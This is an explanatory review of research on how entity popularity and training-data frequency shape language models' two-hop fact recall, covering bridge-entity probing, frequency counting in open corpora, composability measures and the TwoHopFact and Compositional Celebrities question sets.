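# How entity popularity and training-data frequency affect two-hop fact recall in language models

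## Two-hop questions, bridge entities and the ways frequency can matter

Answering a two-hop question requires chaining two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", which a language model (a program trained to predict the next piece of a text) has to complete. The first fact is that John Lennon performed *Imagine*, and the second is that his spouse was Yoko Ono. *Imagine* is the head entity (e1), which is named in the question. Lennon is the unnamed bridge entity (e2), and Ono is the answer entity (e3).

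Models often get each of the two facts right but the combined question wrong. Training-data frequency may explain some of these failures. Perhaps a model can chain facts about John Lennon because its training data mentions him often, but fails with an obscure singer. Frequency can mean how often the data mentions the singer, how often it repeats each fact, or how many texts already contain the whole chain, and each meaning leads to different expectations about when models will fail.

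### Answering in a single forward pass

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces new tokens one at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text once through a fixed stack of layers, a process called a forward pass. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers process information within each position. The stack is not very deep. Llama 3, Meta's openly released model, has 32 layers in its 8-billion-parameter (8B) version and 80 in its 70B version.

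To answer a two-hop question in a single forward pass, the model must find Lennon and then Ono within its stack of layers, without writing anything in between. (Strictly, one pass yields only the first token of the answer.) Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, calls such answers latent, meaning that the model must reply at once, without first writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). Chain of thought makes the task much easier because, once the model has written "John Lennon", the second hop is an ordinary question about a name already in the text.

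### The hop-by-hop account and its 2026 revision

In the usual account, the model performs the two hops in order. Earlier layers identify the performer of *Imagine* and store the result at the position of the song's title. Attention then carries it to the end of the prompt, where later layers retrieve his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes, a technique that copies a model's internal representation from one layer and position into a second prompt designed to elicit a description, then lets the model continue the text. If the continuation names John Lennon, the representation encoded Lennon. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, on questions the model answered correctly, the bridge first became readable at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9.

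They suggest that the model fails when the bridge emerges too late, because the remaining layers may not hold the fact that the second hop needs. In Llama 3 8B the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 for correct answers and 11.9 for wrong ones, though two of the six models showed a slight difference the other way. They also copied representations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gives the model more layers to complete the second hop. This produced the right answer for up to 66% of the failed questions, a best case that uses the best pair of layers for each question.

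*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that a model uses the bridge. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found that the model uses a shortcut (any path to the right answer that skips the bridge) alongside the two-step route.

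So the hop-by-hop route exists, but how much of a model's success it explains is less clear. Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge at the title in only 46% to 75% of the questions their models answered correctly. Their bridges were also popular, because they picked entities with the most statements in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Researchers use such counts as a popularity proxy, a stand-in for training frequency, when they cannot see the training data. The same results may not hold for obscure bridges.

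Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found correct answers even where they could not decode the bridge entity. When Llama 3 3B translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, they could clearly decode the English opposite as an intermediate step. When it went from a film to the director's year of birth, they could decode no sign of the director. Their prompts gave ten solved examples and then the film title alone, with no mention of a director, so the wording did less to prompt the model to identify the bridge entity than "the performer of *Imagine*" does.

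Liu, Liu and colleagues (January 2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenged the idea that models resolve the bridge entity before the answer. They ran Patchscopes on two-, three- and four-hop questions with two fairly small models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the head entity at layer 5.6, which a strict chain cannot produce. The answer preceded the first bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

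For two-hop questions, this is a smaller revision than the title suggests. The two-hop averages still follow the usual order, and in GPT-J even the four-hop answer emerges after the first bridge. Patchscopes output from shallow layers is also noisy, and common entities such as countries can appear in it by chance, so entity frequency can affect the measurement. The inversion in Llama 3's four-hop averages remained after the team applied filters to address this.

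Liu and colleagues replace the fixed sequence with a mixture of routes. Shallow layers recall many candidates at once, some of them directly from the wording of the question, and attention in deeper layers picks out the answer. For a two-hop question their formula comes to this:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop route) × P(bridge | head) × P(answer | bridge) + P(direct route) × P(answer | direct route) + other routes

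Frequency could affect several parts of that sum. Repeating the two single facts in the training data should raise the last two factors of the first term. Training texts that mention the head entity and the answer together should raise the second term without improving composition.

### Four quantities that go by the name of frequency

| Quantity | What to count for the *Imagine* question | What to expect if this is what matters |
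|---|---|---|
| Entity frequency | Mentions of John Lennon | Questions through Lennon go well, whatever the song and whatever the second relation |
| Fact frequency | Texts with *Imagine* and Lennon together and, separately, texts with Lennon and Ono together | The rarer fact sets the limit, so questions through the same bridge can differ widely |
| Head–answer co-occurrence | Texts with *Imagine* and Ono together | The model succeeds even without knowing the bridge, and still succeeds when the prompt drops the word "performer" |
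| Compositional exposure | Texts that use the marriage of Lennon and Ono as one link in a longer chain | Two much-repeated facts fail to combine if training only ever presented them singly |

In ordinary text, all four tend to rise together. A famous singer is mentioned more often, has better-documented songs and a better-documented marriage, and has more writers who state these facts in the same sentence. A correlation between page views and two-hop success is therefore compatible with every row of the table. Entity type is also confounded with frequency. On the SOCRATES question set, models compose facts well when the bridge entity is a country and badly when it is a year, and countries are also among the entities that texts mention most.

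The frequency of a fact in training data affects whether a model knows it, and may also affect how readily the model retrieves a fact it knows. Experimenters usually judge this ease of retrieval, called salience, by eye rather than by counting occurrences in a corpus. Very high frequency can make a two-hop question closer to a one-hop question. Greenblatt points out that "17th US president" is so common a way of introducing Andrew Johnson that a model can practically read the phrase as his name when asked for the 17th president's birthday.

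Head–answer co-occurrence is the quantity most likely to mislead an experimenter, as in the *Imagine* question, because a text about the song may well mention Ono. To control for this, Biran and colleagues gave each model two shortened prompts, "The spouse of *Imagine* is" and "The spouse of the performer is", and excluded any question that the model still answered correctly. The first prompt detects an association between head and answer, and the second detects a guess at a popular answer, but neither detects every shortcut. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, expect a model to combine several routes, from shallow matching of words that occur together to real multi-hop reasoning, so a single correct answer may depend on both.

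Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, offer a hypothesis for why compositional exposure should matter separately, even when the model already knows both facts. In training on single facts, the model learns to produce "Lennon" as the output of one lookup and to read "Lennon" as the input of another. A two-hop question needs one internal representation to serve both purposes, and a representation tuned for output may be a poor input. If they are right, repeating each fact more often would not by itself fix the failure.

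An experiment with artificial facts supports the distinction. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind these language models, from scratch. The training data included every fact on its own but left 5% of the facts out of all two-hop examples. Two-hop accuracy stayed near chance however long training ran when the second hop came from that 5%, but it rose late in training when only the first hop did. Appearing in two-hop examples seems to matter much more for the second fact than for the first, at least in this artificial setting.

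### Accuracy, coverage and composability

Frequency can also raise two-hop accuracy without touching composition, simply by adding to what the model knows. An accounting identity keeps the parts separate:

accuracy = coverage × composability + shortcut successes

Coverage is the share of two-hop questions for which the model knows both single facts. Latent composability, or composability for short, is the share of those questions that the model answers correctly without written reasoning. Shortcut successes are correct answers to questions for which the model does not know at least one of the facts, as a share of all questions. By definition, overall accuracy equals coverage times composability, plus shortcut successes. Composability can still include some shortcuts, because a model that knows both facts may reach the right answer by association instead of by combining them.

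In Liu and colleagues' data, for example, GPT-J recalled all the single facts for 531 two-hop questions and answered 233 of those questions correctly, a composability of 44%. Llama 3 8B recalled them for 1,029 and answered 609 correctly, or 59%. The two percentages describe different sets of questions, so it can be badly misleading to conclude from them that Llama, the stronger model, is better at composing facts.

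Here is an invented example. A test has 100 questions with frequent bridges and 100 with rare ones, and there are no shortcut successes.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent bridges: knows both facts | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Frequent bridges: composes | 50%, so 40 right | 55%, so 55 right |
| Rare bridges: knows both facts | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Rare bridges: composes | 10%, so 1 right | 15%, so 9 right |
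| Overall accuracy | 41 of 200 (20.5%) | 64 of 200 (32%) |
| Overall composability | 41 of 90 (46%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |

The large model is more accurate and composes better on both frequent and rare bridges, yet its overall composability is lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Composability is measured only on questions whose facts a model recalls, and frequent bridges make up 89% of those questions for the small model (80 of 90) but only 62.5% for the large model (100 of 160). If the large model had kept the small model's rates of 50% on frequent bridges and 10% on rare ones, recalling more facts would by itself have lowered composability from 46% to 35%. Because the large model also composes better, its actual composability is 40%.

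Accuracy alone greatly overstates how much better the large model is at composition, while overall composability alone makes it look worse than the small model. If the large model kept its larger stock of facts but composed them at the small model's rates, it would score 28%. So 7.5 of the 11.5 points it gains in accuracy come from knowing more facts, and 4 come from composing them better.

Published comparisons across model sizes are open to the same distortion. Khandelwal and Pavlick report the compositionality gap, which is the share of questions that a model gets wrong although it solves each hop, or one minus composability. Over four tasks the gap fell from 72% in the 1B version of Llama 3 to 39% in the 405B version. Each figure covers the questions whose hops that particular model could solve. If the questions that only the larger model could enter were harder ones, the true improvement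 is bigger than the figures suggest. (Two of the four tasks concern antonyms and arithmetic, so the gap is in any case a rough guide to facts about entities.)

One remedy is to compare models only on facts that all of them know. In the invented example, suppose that the large model knows everything the small one knows and composes these shared facts at its usual rates. On the 90 shared questions, the small model still gets 41 right, and the large model would get 45.5 right on average, 44 with frequent bridges and 1.5 with rare ones. Composability now correctly rises from 46% to 51%, because both models are tested on the same mix of frequent and rare bridges.

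Restricting the comparison to the 90 shared questions leaves only 10 with rare bridges, and the models differ by half a question on those ten. The 50 rare-bridge questions whose facts only the large model recalls are excluded, so the 51% would be the same whether it composed all of them or none. The ten that remain are also atypical, because they rely on rare facts that even a small model learned, presumably the better-documented ones. Each weaker model added to the comparison shortens the list further.

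## Counting how often facts appear, and what the counts predict for single facts

The most reliable way to count how often John Lennon's name appears in a model's training data is to search that data. Few developers publish it, so most direct counts come from a few open models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its OLMo models with their training data, which for the early versions was an 11-terabyte corpus called Dolma. GPT-J and the Pythia models were trained on an older public corpus, the Pile.

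### Counting names, entities and facts

The simplest method is to search the training data for an entity's names. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for the entities in a cleaned subset of Wikidata, adding up the hits in the Dolma corpus for every name listed for each entity. Scanning the raw text for 100 entities took 20 hours, but a compressed index built for the study did this in 20 minutes. About two-thirds of the entities with English names had fewer than 1,000 hits, and about 5% had more than 100,000.

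Names are ambiguous, though. "Buffalo" can mean a city, its football team or an animal. Searching for names also misses many mentions, because a text about the team will soon switch to "the Bills" or "they". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by labelling 400 million entity mentions in English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens). They trained 12 small models on this text, from 170 million to 1 billion parameters. The labels come from three sources. Wikipedia's hyperlinks are the most reliable, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article. An entity linker, a program that uses context to decide which entity a name refers to, finds further mentions. Coreference resolution then connects phrases such as "the team" to the name they stand for. Because the researchers know the order of each model's training data, they can also tell at which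 training steps a given entity appeared.

They compared this with name searches on 1,000 entities, using another language model to judge whether each retrieved passage was about the entity. LMEnt's labels found more correct passages than the name searches for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of search. As the number of passages per entity grew, at least 97% of the passages LMEnt found were still correct, compared with 84% for a search on the main name and 27% for a looser search on all aliases. Adding aliases made the name searches worse because it brought in so many false mentions. Counts that sum over aliases, like those of He and colleagues, are therefore probably far too high for some entities.

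Careful labelling is expensive. It took five days on eight high-end GPUs, for a corpus more than 500 times smaller than Dolma, and ordinary web pages lack Wikipedia's tidy links. (Gottesman and colleagues found that the entity linker works reasonably well by itself, so the method could extend to other text.)

Researchers usually estimate how often a fact appears by counting the texts that contain both its subject and its object. A text that mentions France and Paris may not state that Paris is the capital, but earlier work found this count a good approximation for factual relations. Existing search tools count whole documents, but training splits long documents into sequences of fixed length, so a model may process "France" and "Paris" from the same document separately. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore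 counted within the actual training sequences. Their tool searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms in about a day on 900 processors. The correction was small, as the two kinds of count correlated at 0.99 and document counts were about 6% too high. The larger benefit is that sequence counts can stop at any point in training, so researchers can compare a half-trained model with the data used to train it up to then.

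### Stand-ins for closed training data

Common measures of popularity are poor proxies for how often an entity appears in training data. He and colleagues counted how often each entity appears in Wikidata, as the subject or object of a statement, and compared this with their Dolma counts. The logarithms of the two counts had a correlation of 0.29, so a straight-line fit on the log Wikidata counts would explain only about 8% of the variation in the log Dolma counts.

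Some of the disagreement must come from the Dolma counts, which ambiguous aliases can badly inflate, so cleaner counts might agree better. Even so, a Wikidata count is weak evidence that a model has read a lot about someone. The bridges that Biran and colleagues chose by Wikidata count may vary in training frequency far more than the word "popular" implies.

Another weakness of page views is that they describe only one entity, while a question involves both a subject and an answer. Gottesman and colleagues tested several indicators on PopQA, a set of questions about single facts. The number of passages mentioning both subject and answer tracked accuracy best, ahead of page views and accurate counts of the subject or the answer alone. The pattern held for models whose training data went well beyond Wikipedia.

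Another option is to count in an open corpus and assume that closed ones resemble it, as the makers of SOCRATES did when filtering their questions. He and colleagues offer some support for this. Their Dolma counts predicted much the same frequency effects in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose training data is undisclosed, as in the OLMo 2 models. (Even for OLMo 2 the counts are a stand-in of sorts, because Ai2 trained those models on a later mixture of text.)

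### One entity under several names

All these counts treat an entity as a single thing, but a question has to use one of its names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) kept each fact fixed and changed only the name. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to *The New York Times*, and tested 13 models on about 30,000 versions of 14,672 facts.

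Pythia 12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but it answered "actor" when asked for the occupation of Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms. In another case the model did better with the alias, giving the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, the same footballer. Changes in spelling or punctuation rarely mattered, while aliases and especially initials often changed whether the answer was correct. Larger models were usually more consistent, though none was fully consistent.

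Entities that appear often in the training data also tend to have names that appear often, so Nishida and colleagues used partial correlations to separate the entity's total count, under all its names, from the count of a particular name. A partial correlation measures how closely one count tracks accuracy when the other is held constant. For an entity's usual name, only the entity's total count correlated with accuracy. In Pythia 12B its partial correlation was 0.15, against −0.01 for the count of the name itself. For alternative names, both counts correlated with accuracy. In OLMo 2, the correlation was stronger for the entity's total count in the 1B model (0.13 against 0.08) but stronger for the count of the particular name in the 32B model (0.11 against 0.07).

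These correlations are weak, and they come from a selected sample. The team had to drop every case in which the linker never found the name in the corpus. About 14% of the questions remained, presumably those about better-documented entities.

For a two-hop question, the result applies most directly to the head entity, because the question names that entity. A badly chosen name for the song could make a model fail at the first hop even if it has learned a lot about the song. The prompt doesn't name the bridge, so total mentions of Lennon, under any name, seem the more sensible count for it, although Nishida and colleagues tested only single facts.

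### What the counts predict for single facts

Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, linked the entities in trivia questions to training documents and found that models answer correctly less often when the relevant facts are rare in the training data. Mallen and colleagues (2023) introduced the PopQA dataset in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that models are also less accurate on questions about less popular entities.

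A model's average score on such a question set depends heavily on how many rare facts the set contains. The best LMEnt model answers 7.4% of PopQA correctly, but 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appear together. OLMo-1B, trained on far more data, scores 10.4% overall and the same 66% on those frequent facts, so its small advantage comes from rarer ones.

All the LMEnt models were trained on the same text, so comparing them shows the effect of size. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on facts below that threshold. The largest model has only 1 billion parameters, so the threshold may well be different for bigger models.

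Frequency is also far from a complete explanation. Between checkpoints (saved copies of a model in mid-training) 20,000 steps apart, the 1B model newly learned 8% of facts that had appeared in only 1 to 10 training passages, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than 1,000. Wording may account for part of this. Among frequent facts, the ones the model got right had more often appeared with both entities named outright, rather than referred to as "he" or "the 47th president".

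Recall can also depend on which entity the question names first. He and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B to confirm marriages between a famous person, with at least 100,000 mentions in Dolma, and an obscure one, with fewer than 1,000. The model confirmed 71% of the marriages when the question named the famous spouse first ("Is A married to B?") and 45% when it named the obscure spouse first. The order made no difference when both spouses were famous. Both wordings express the same fact, with the same co-occurrence count, so fact frequency cannot explain the gap. He and colleagues suspect that texts usually put the famous entity first, as the subject of the sentence.

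A two-hop question fixes the direction of both hops. If the head is obscure and the bridge is famous, the first hop goes from the obscure entity to the famous one, which is the weaker direction, and the second starts from the famous entity, which is the stronger direction. This inference is somewhat uncertain because confirming a fact with "yes" is easier than producing it, and a famous name is also easier to guess.

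Recent large models still perform better on facts about popular entities, at least by one measure. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) prompted models to list all the facts they could about an entity and checked the lists against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the model listed. It grouped entities by number of Wikidata statements and sampled 200 from each group.

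| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 recall clearly more about the most popular 5% of entities, with little difference between the other two groups. The two models' precision moves in opposite directions, plausibly because GPT-5.4 omits uncertain facts while DeepSeek includes them. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 entities that do not exist, GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 and DeepSeek for 43.

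These recall figures do not measure the share of facts a model knows. The prompt told models to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones, which by itself could raise recall for the popular group. Even the least popular entities were not very obscure, since each had at least 10 Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of reasonable length. The sorting also relies on Wikidata, the proxy that agreed poorly with Dolma. Similar recall in the first two columns may only mean that the difference between 15 and 35 statements is a poor guide to training frequency.

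In the main experiment, which did not split entities by popularity, a combined score for precision and recall rose with the logarithm of parameter count across ten open-weight models (a correlation of 0.85). There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but scored below a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion. The developers trained these models on different data, so the trend also reflects other improvements that accompanied size.

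### Linear representations and exposure thresholds

Accuracy measures whether a model can produce a fact but gives little information about how the model stores it. Merullo and colleagues looked for a simple internal structure and asked how much exposure a model needs to form it.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which a model completes with "trumpet". Call its internal representation of Miles Davis, at some middle layer, s. The remaining layers turn s into a final representation from which the model reads off the next word. That computation, F, is complicated, and it also depends on the rest of the prompt, c. For some relations, however, one simple formula approximates it well for nearly every musician:

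F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W and the vector b stay the same for the whole relation. To estimate W, the researchers take eight examples, measure how the final representation changes when they nudge s in each direction (the Jacobian, ∂F/∂s), and average the results. The vector b is the average of what remains, F(s, c) − (∂F/∂s)s. If the formula works across the relation, the model represents that relation linearly.

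The causality score tests whether the formula captures something the model really uses. Suppose the aim is to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The researchers run the formula backwards to find the change in s that should turn the final representation for "trumpet" into the one for "guitar":

new s = s + W⁺(o_guitar − o_trumpet)

W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W, and the two o terms are the final representations for the two instruments. The new s goes into the model, and the remaining layers run as usual. The causality score is the share of these edits that switch the prediction to the intended object. Merullo and colleagues preferred it to checking only whether the formula predicts the same word as the model, because a barely trained model that always repeats one word can score well on that simpler test.

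They applied this to 24 factual relations in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, and followed the OLMo models through eight checkpoints. The causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together. It correlated less with mentions of the subjects alone (0.66) and of the objects alone (0.59). As in LMEnt, how often the pair appears together is a better predictor than how well known either entity is.

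Above a certain average count, the score was almost always over 0.9, which the researchers treat as nearly perfectly linear. That threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This held whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training.

A model can recall facts without such a representation. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few solved examples, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average and the causality score was 44%. The threshold therefore marks how often facts must appear for a clean, uniform representation to become reliable, and a model can know facts that appear far less often.

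The analysis also treats each whole relation as one data point. With 24 relations, a few that involve countries can account for much of the correlation, so entity type is a confound here too. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, since supporting one would have required retraining the models on altered data.

Still, the thresholds suggest that larger models may answer more two-hop questions even if they are no better at chaining facts. If OLMo-7B needs a quarter of the exposure that OLMo-1B needs, it can form good representations of more relations from the same text. This is only a reasonable guess, because the comparison covers just three models and GPT-J was trained on different data. The benefit would also vary across entities. Two-thirds of the entities in He and colleagues' count have fewer than 1,000 hits of any kind in Dolma, so their individual facts cannot reach even the lowest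 of the three thresholds.

The experiments do not test whether a clean representation of each fact makes the two easier to chain. It may not, because the formula starts from a representation at a middle layer and ends with one at the last layer, so the output of "performer of" is not in the right form to serve as the input of "spouse of". This resembles the mismatch that Balesni, Korbak and Evans proposed as a reason why two known facts may fail to combine. One could test this by taking two-hop questions for which a model knows both facts and comparing those whose relations lie above the threshold with those whose relations lie below it.

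Researchers can also estimate training counts from a model's representations, which could eventually give them a better proxy for those counts. Merullo and colleagues used OLMo-7B to train a statistical model that estimates how often an object appears in training data from how linear its relation is. When they applied it to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Individual estimates can still be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the method estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. For co-occurrence counts, which matter most here, the method was at best modestly better than guessing the average.

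### Frequency and the strategy a model learns

Frequency can affect how a model answers a question as well as what it knows. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France is mentioned about three times as often in the training data, so a model that simply picks the more familiar name will get it wrong.

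They trained small models (163 million parameters) from scratch on ordinary text plus a small share of solved comparisons. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the model's choices from three things: which entity had appeared more often in training so far, which one the question mentioned first, and which one was actually larger. They then removed each predictor in turn to measure how much less accurate their predictions became.

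When solved comparisons made up 0.1% of the training text, the models went through three phases. They first chose the more frequent entity, then favoured the entity in a particular position in the question, and finally compared the true values. With 0.01% or none, they never reached the third phase, and with 1% they skipped the second. The frequency phase looked the same in every case, peaking around step 200.

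The researchers then changed the frequencies. A few countries get most of the mentions in natural text, and when the researchers selected text so that countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. When they also evened out the solved comparisons, the phase almost disappeared, and the models learned the correct comparison soonest. Unlike Merullo and colleagues' correlations, this is experimental evidence, but it has one weakness, which is that selecting text to even out the countries also changes the topics in the training text.

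The same order appeared in OLMo 2 models that Ai2 had trained on natural text. At the first checkpoint of the 32B model, frequency best explained its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent entity is usually the wrong answer. When the task was to compare country areas, the 32B model began to compare true values after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about 1 trillion, while the 1B and 7B models never did. The small models also kept a bias towards frequent entities after the first phase, and late in training they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent entity.

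Comparing two countries' areas differs from chaining two facts because the question names both entities, so the model has no bridge entity to find. But both tasks require the model to use two facts it has retrieved, and in both it can guess instead. In Chan and colleagues' data, a country's frequency correlates with its area at 0.62, so a model that guesses the more frequent country is larger will often be right, and its accuracy alone could be mistaken for knowledge of geography.

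## The first measurements: Compositional Celebrities and TwoHopFact

Two early question sets shaped the study of two-hop recall. Compositional Celebrities (2022) measured how often a model that knows two facts fails to combine them. Researchers used TwoHopFact (February 2024) to look inside models and test each hop separately. The main results from both sets come from OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2, and much better models have followed. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of a newer set of two-hop questions, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. The early results still matter because researchers have reused their definitions and tried to fix their weaknesses in later experiments.

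### Celebrities and the countries they come from

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, published 2023) uses questions meant to be impossible for a model to answer from memory alone. Each question combines facts that are common separately but that few texts should state together. For example, many texts mention that John Lennon was born in Britain, and many give Britain's calling code as 44, but hardly anyone has a reason to write down the calling code of Lennon's country of birth.

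Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) later reused 6,547 of these questions in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*. They fall into 14 types, all about the country where a celebrity was born, and only 117 countries serve as bridges. The heads are famous people, and the bridges are among the most frequently mentioned entities. If entity frequency helps composition, these conditions are favourable, and the results may not carry over to an obscure singer or a small company.

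### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap (one minus composability) and measured it in GPT-3 models of several sizes. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, accuracy on single facts rose faster with model size than accuracy on two-hop questions, and the gap did not shrink.

A constant gap is enough to produce that slower rise. If every model combines half of the pairs it knows, two-hop accuracy rises half as fast as the share of pairs known. A constant gap also doesn't prove that larger GPT-3 models were no better at composition, because each model's gap is measured on a different set of known facts. Larger models could be better at composition and still show the same gap if the additional facts they know are harder to combine.

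### Confidence in the single facts

Press and colleagues found an early sign that GPT-3's two-hop success depends on its confidence in the single facts, as well as on whether it gets them right. Cases where a model gets both facts right can therefore range from facts it is nearly certain of to facts it only just gets right.

A model that chains facts perfectly can still fail two-hop questions if its knowledge is weak. In an invented example, a model is asked where a singer was born and gives Britain a probability of 40%, Australia 30% and New Zealand 30%. It answers "Britain", which is correct. It also knows every country's currency. Asked for the currency of the singer's country of birth, it gives "pound" 40% and "dollar" 60%, because Australia and New Zealand both use dollars. It answers "dollar", and the question counts towards the compositionality gap, although the only problem was the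 model's uncertainty about where the singer was born.

Shalev and colleagues found signs that models carry several candidate bridges forward like this. At each layer of four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, they converted the model's internal representation into scores for the 117 countries. They then used linear regression to predict the last layer's scores for the possible answers from these country scores. From about two-thirds of the way through the model, the country scores explained on average more than half of the variation in the answer scores. For calling codes in Llama 2 13B, they explained 86%. Averaged over question types, the country scores in the middle layers predicted the final output better than the answer scores in those layers did.

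The pattern also held for invented people, about whom the models could know nothing. This evidence is correlational because Shalev and colleagues did not change the country scores to see whether the answers changed. A celebrity's name could activate a country and its calling code independently, though the researchers argue that this is less likely when several countries and their matching answers rank in the same order of strength.

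When a celebrity is mentioned often in training, the model probably assigns more probability to the right country, which would link confidence to frequency. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-3, because its training data is not public. Confidence may also reflect head–answer co-occurrence, which tends to rise with a celebrity's fame.

A model that reliably knows both facts may still fail to combine them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested composition only on facts that a model knew stably, since one correct answer can be luck. Three base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) were stable on fewer than 15% of single facts, compared with 79% to 90% for four models with that training. Two training recipes produced very different rates of composition, even though the resulting knowledge of single facts was statistically indistinguishable. The samples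 are small, often a few dozen chains, but the results suggest that the strength of single facts explains only part of the gap.

### How TwoHopFact measured each hop

A wrong answer can result from a failure at either hop. Yang and colleagues built TwoHopFact to test the hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It has 45,595 two-hop prompts, each paired with a one-hop prompt about the bridge. For example, in the two-hop prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

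The TwoHopFact prompts cover 52 composition types, such as "birth city of novel's author" and "stock exchange of video game's developer", so their bridge entities are much more varied than countries alone. Yang and colleagues chose the relations by hand and tried to select well-known entities by taking those with the most reference links in Wikidata. Some of the selected entities were still not famous. For example, one prompt is about the headquarters of the organisation led by John Perry, the chief executive of Bluefin Payment Systems. Yang and colleagues report results by composition type rather than by popularity, so the results give only indirect evidence about frequency.

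For the first hop, they measured how strongly the model recalls the bridge at the end of its description, here "the singer of 'Superstition'". They took the internal representation x at a given layer and applied the model's own output step to it, as if that layer were the last:

recall = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) · W), read off at the first token of the bridge's name

W is the matrix that turns a representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is the log probability of "Stevie", assuming it is a single token. Yang and colleagues left out a bias term because it often reflects how common a token is, and they did not want common names to score well for that reason alone.

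They then changed the description so that it no longer referred to Stevie Wonder, replacing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). They counted how often recall of "Stevie" was higher with the original description than with the altered one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Because the comparison uses the same name under both prompts, a famous bridge entity has no automatic advantage.

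For the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall of the bridge helps the model use what it knows about that entity. They compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt, p₂, with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁:

consistency = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when two sets of predictions differ. They nudged x in the direction that most increases recall of the bridge and calculated whether consistency would rise or fall. If the model uses the bridge, a nudge towards "Stevie" should bring the two sets of predictions closer. By chance, consistency would again rise 50% of the time.

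| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 71% (18 types) | 72% (25) | 78% (34) |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63% (21 types) | 64% (27) | 76% (38) |
| Second hop | 64% (10 types) | 65% (7) | 61% (5) |

The percentages are for each model's best layer, and the brackets show how many of the 52 composition types exceeded 80% at their own best layer. First-hop recall clearly improved with model size, but the second hop did not, and the number of types with strong evidence for the second hop fell by half. That fall is harder to dismiss as noise because the 70B model has more layers to pick the best result from.

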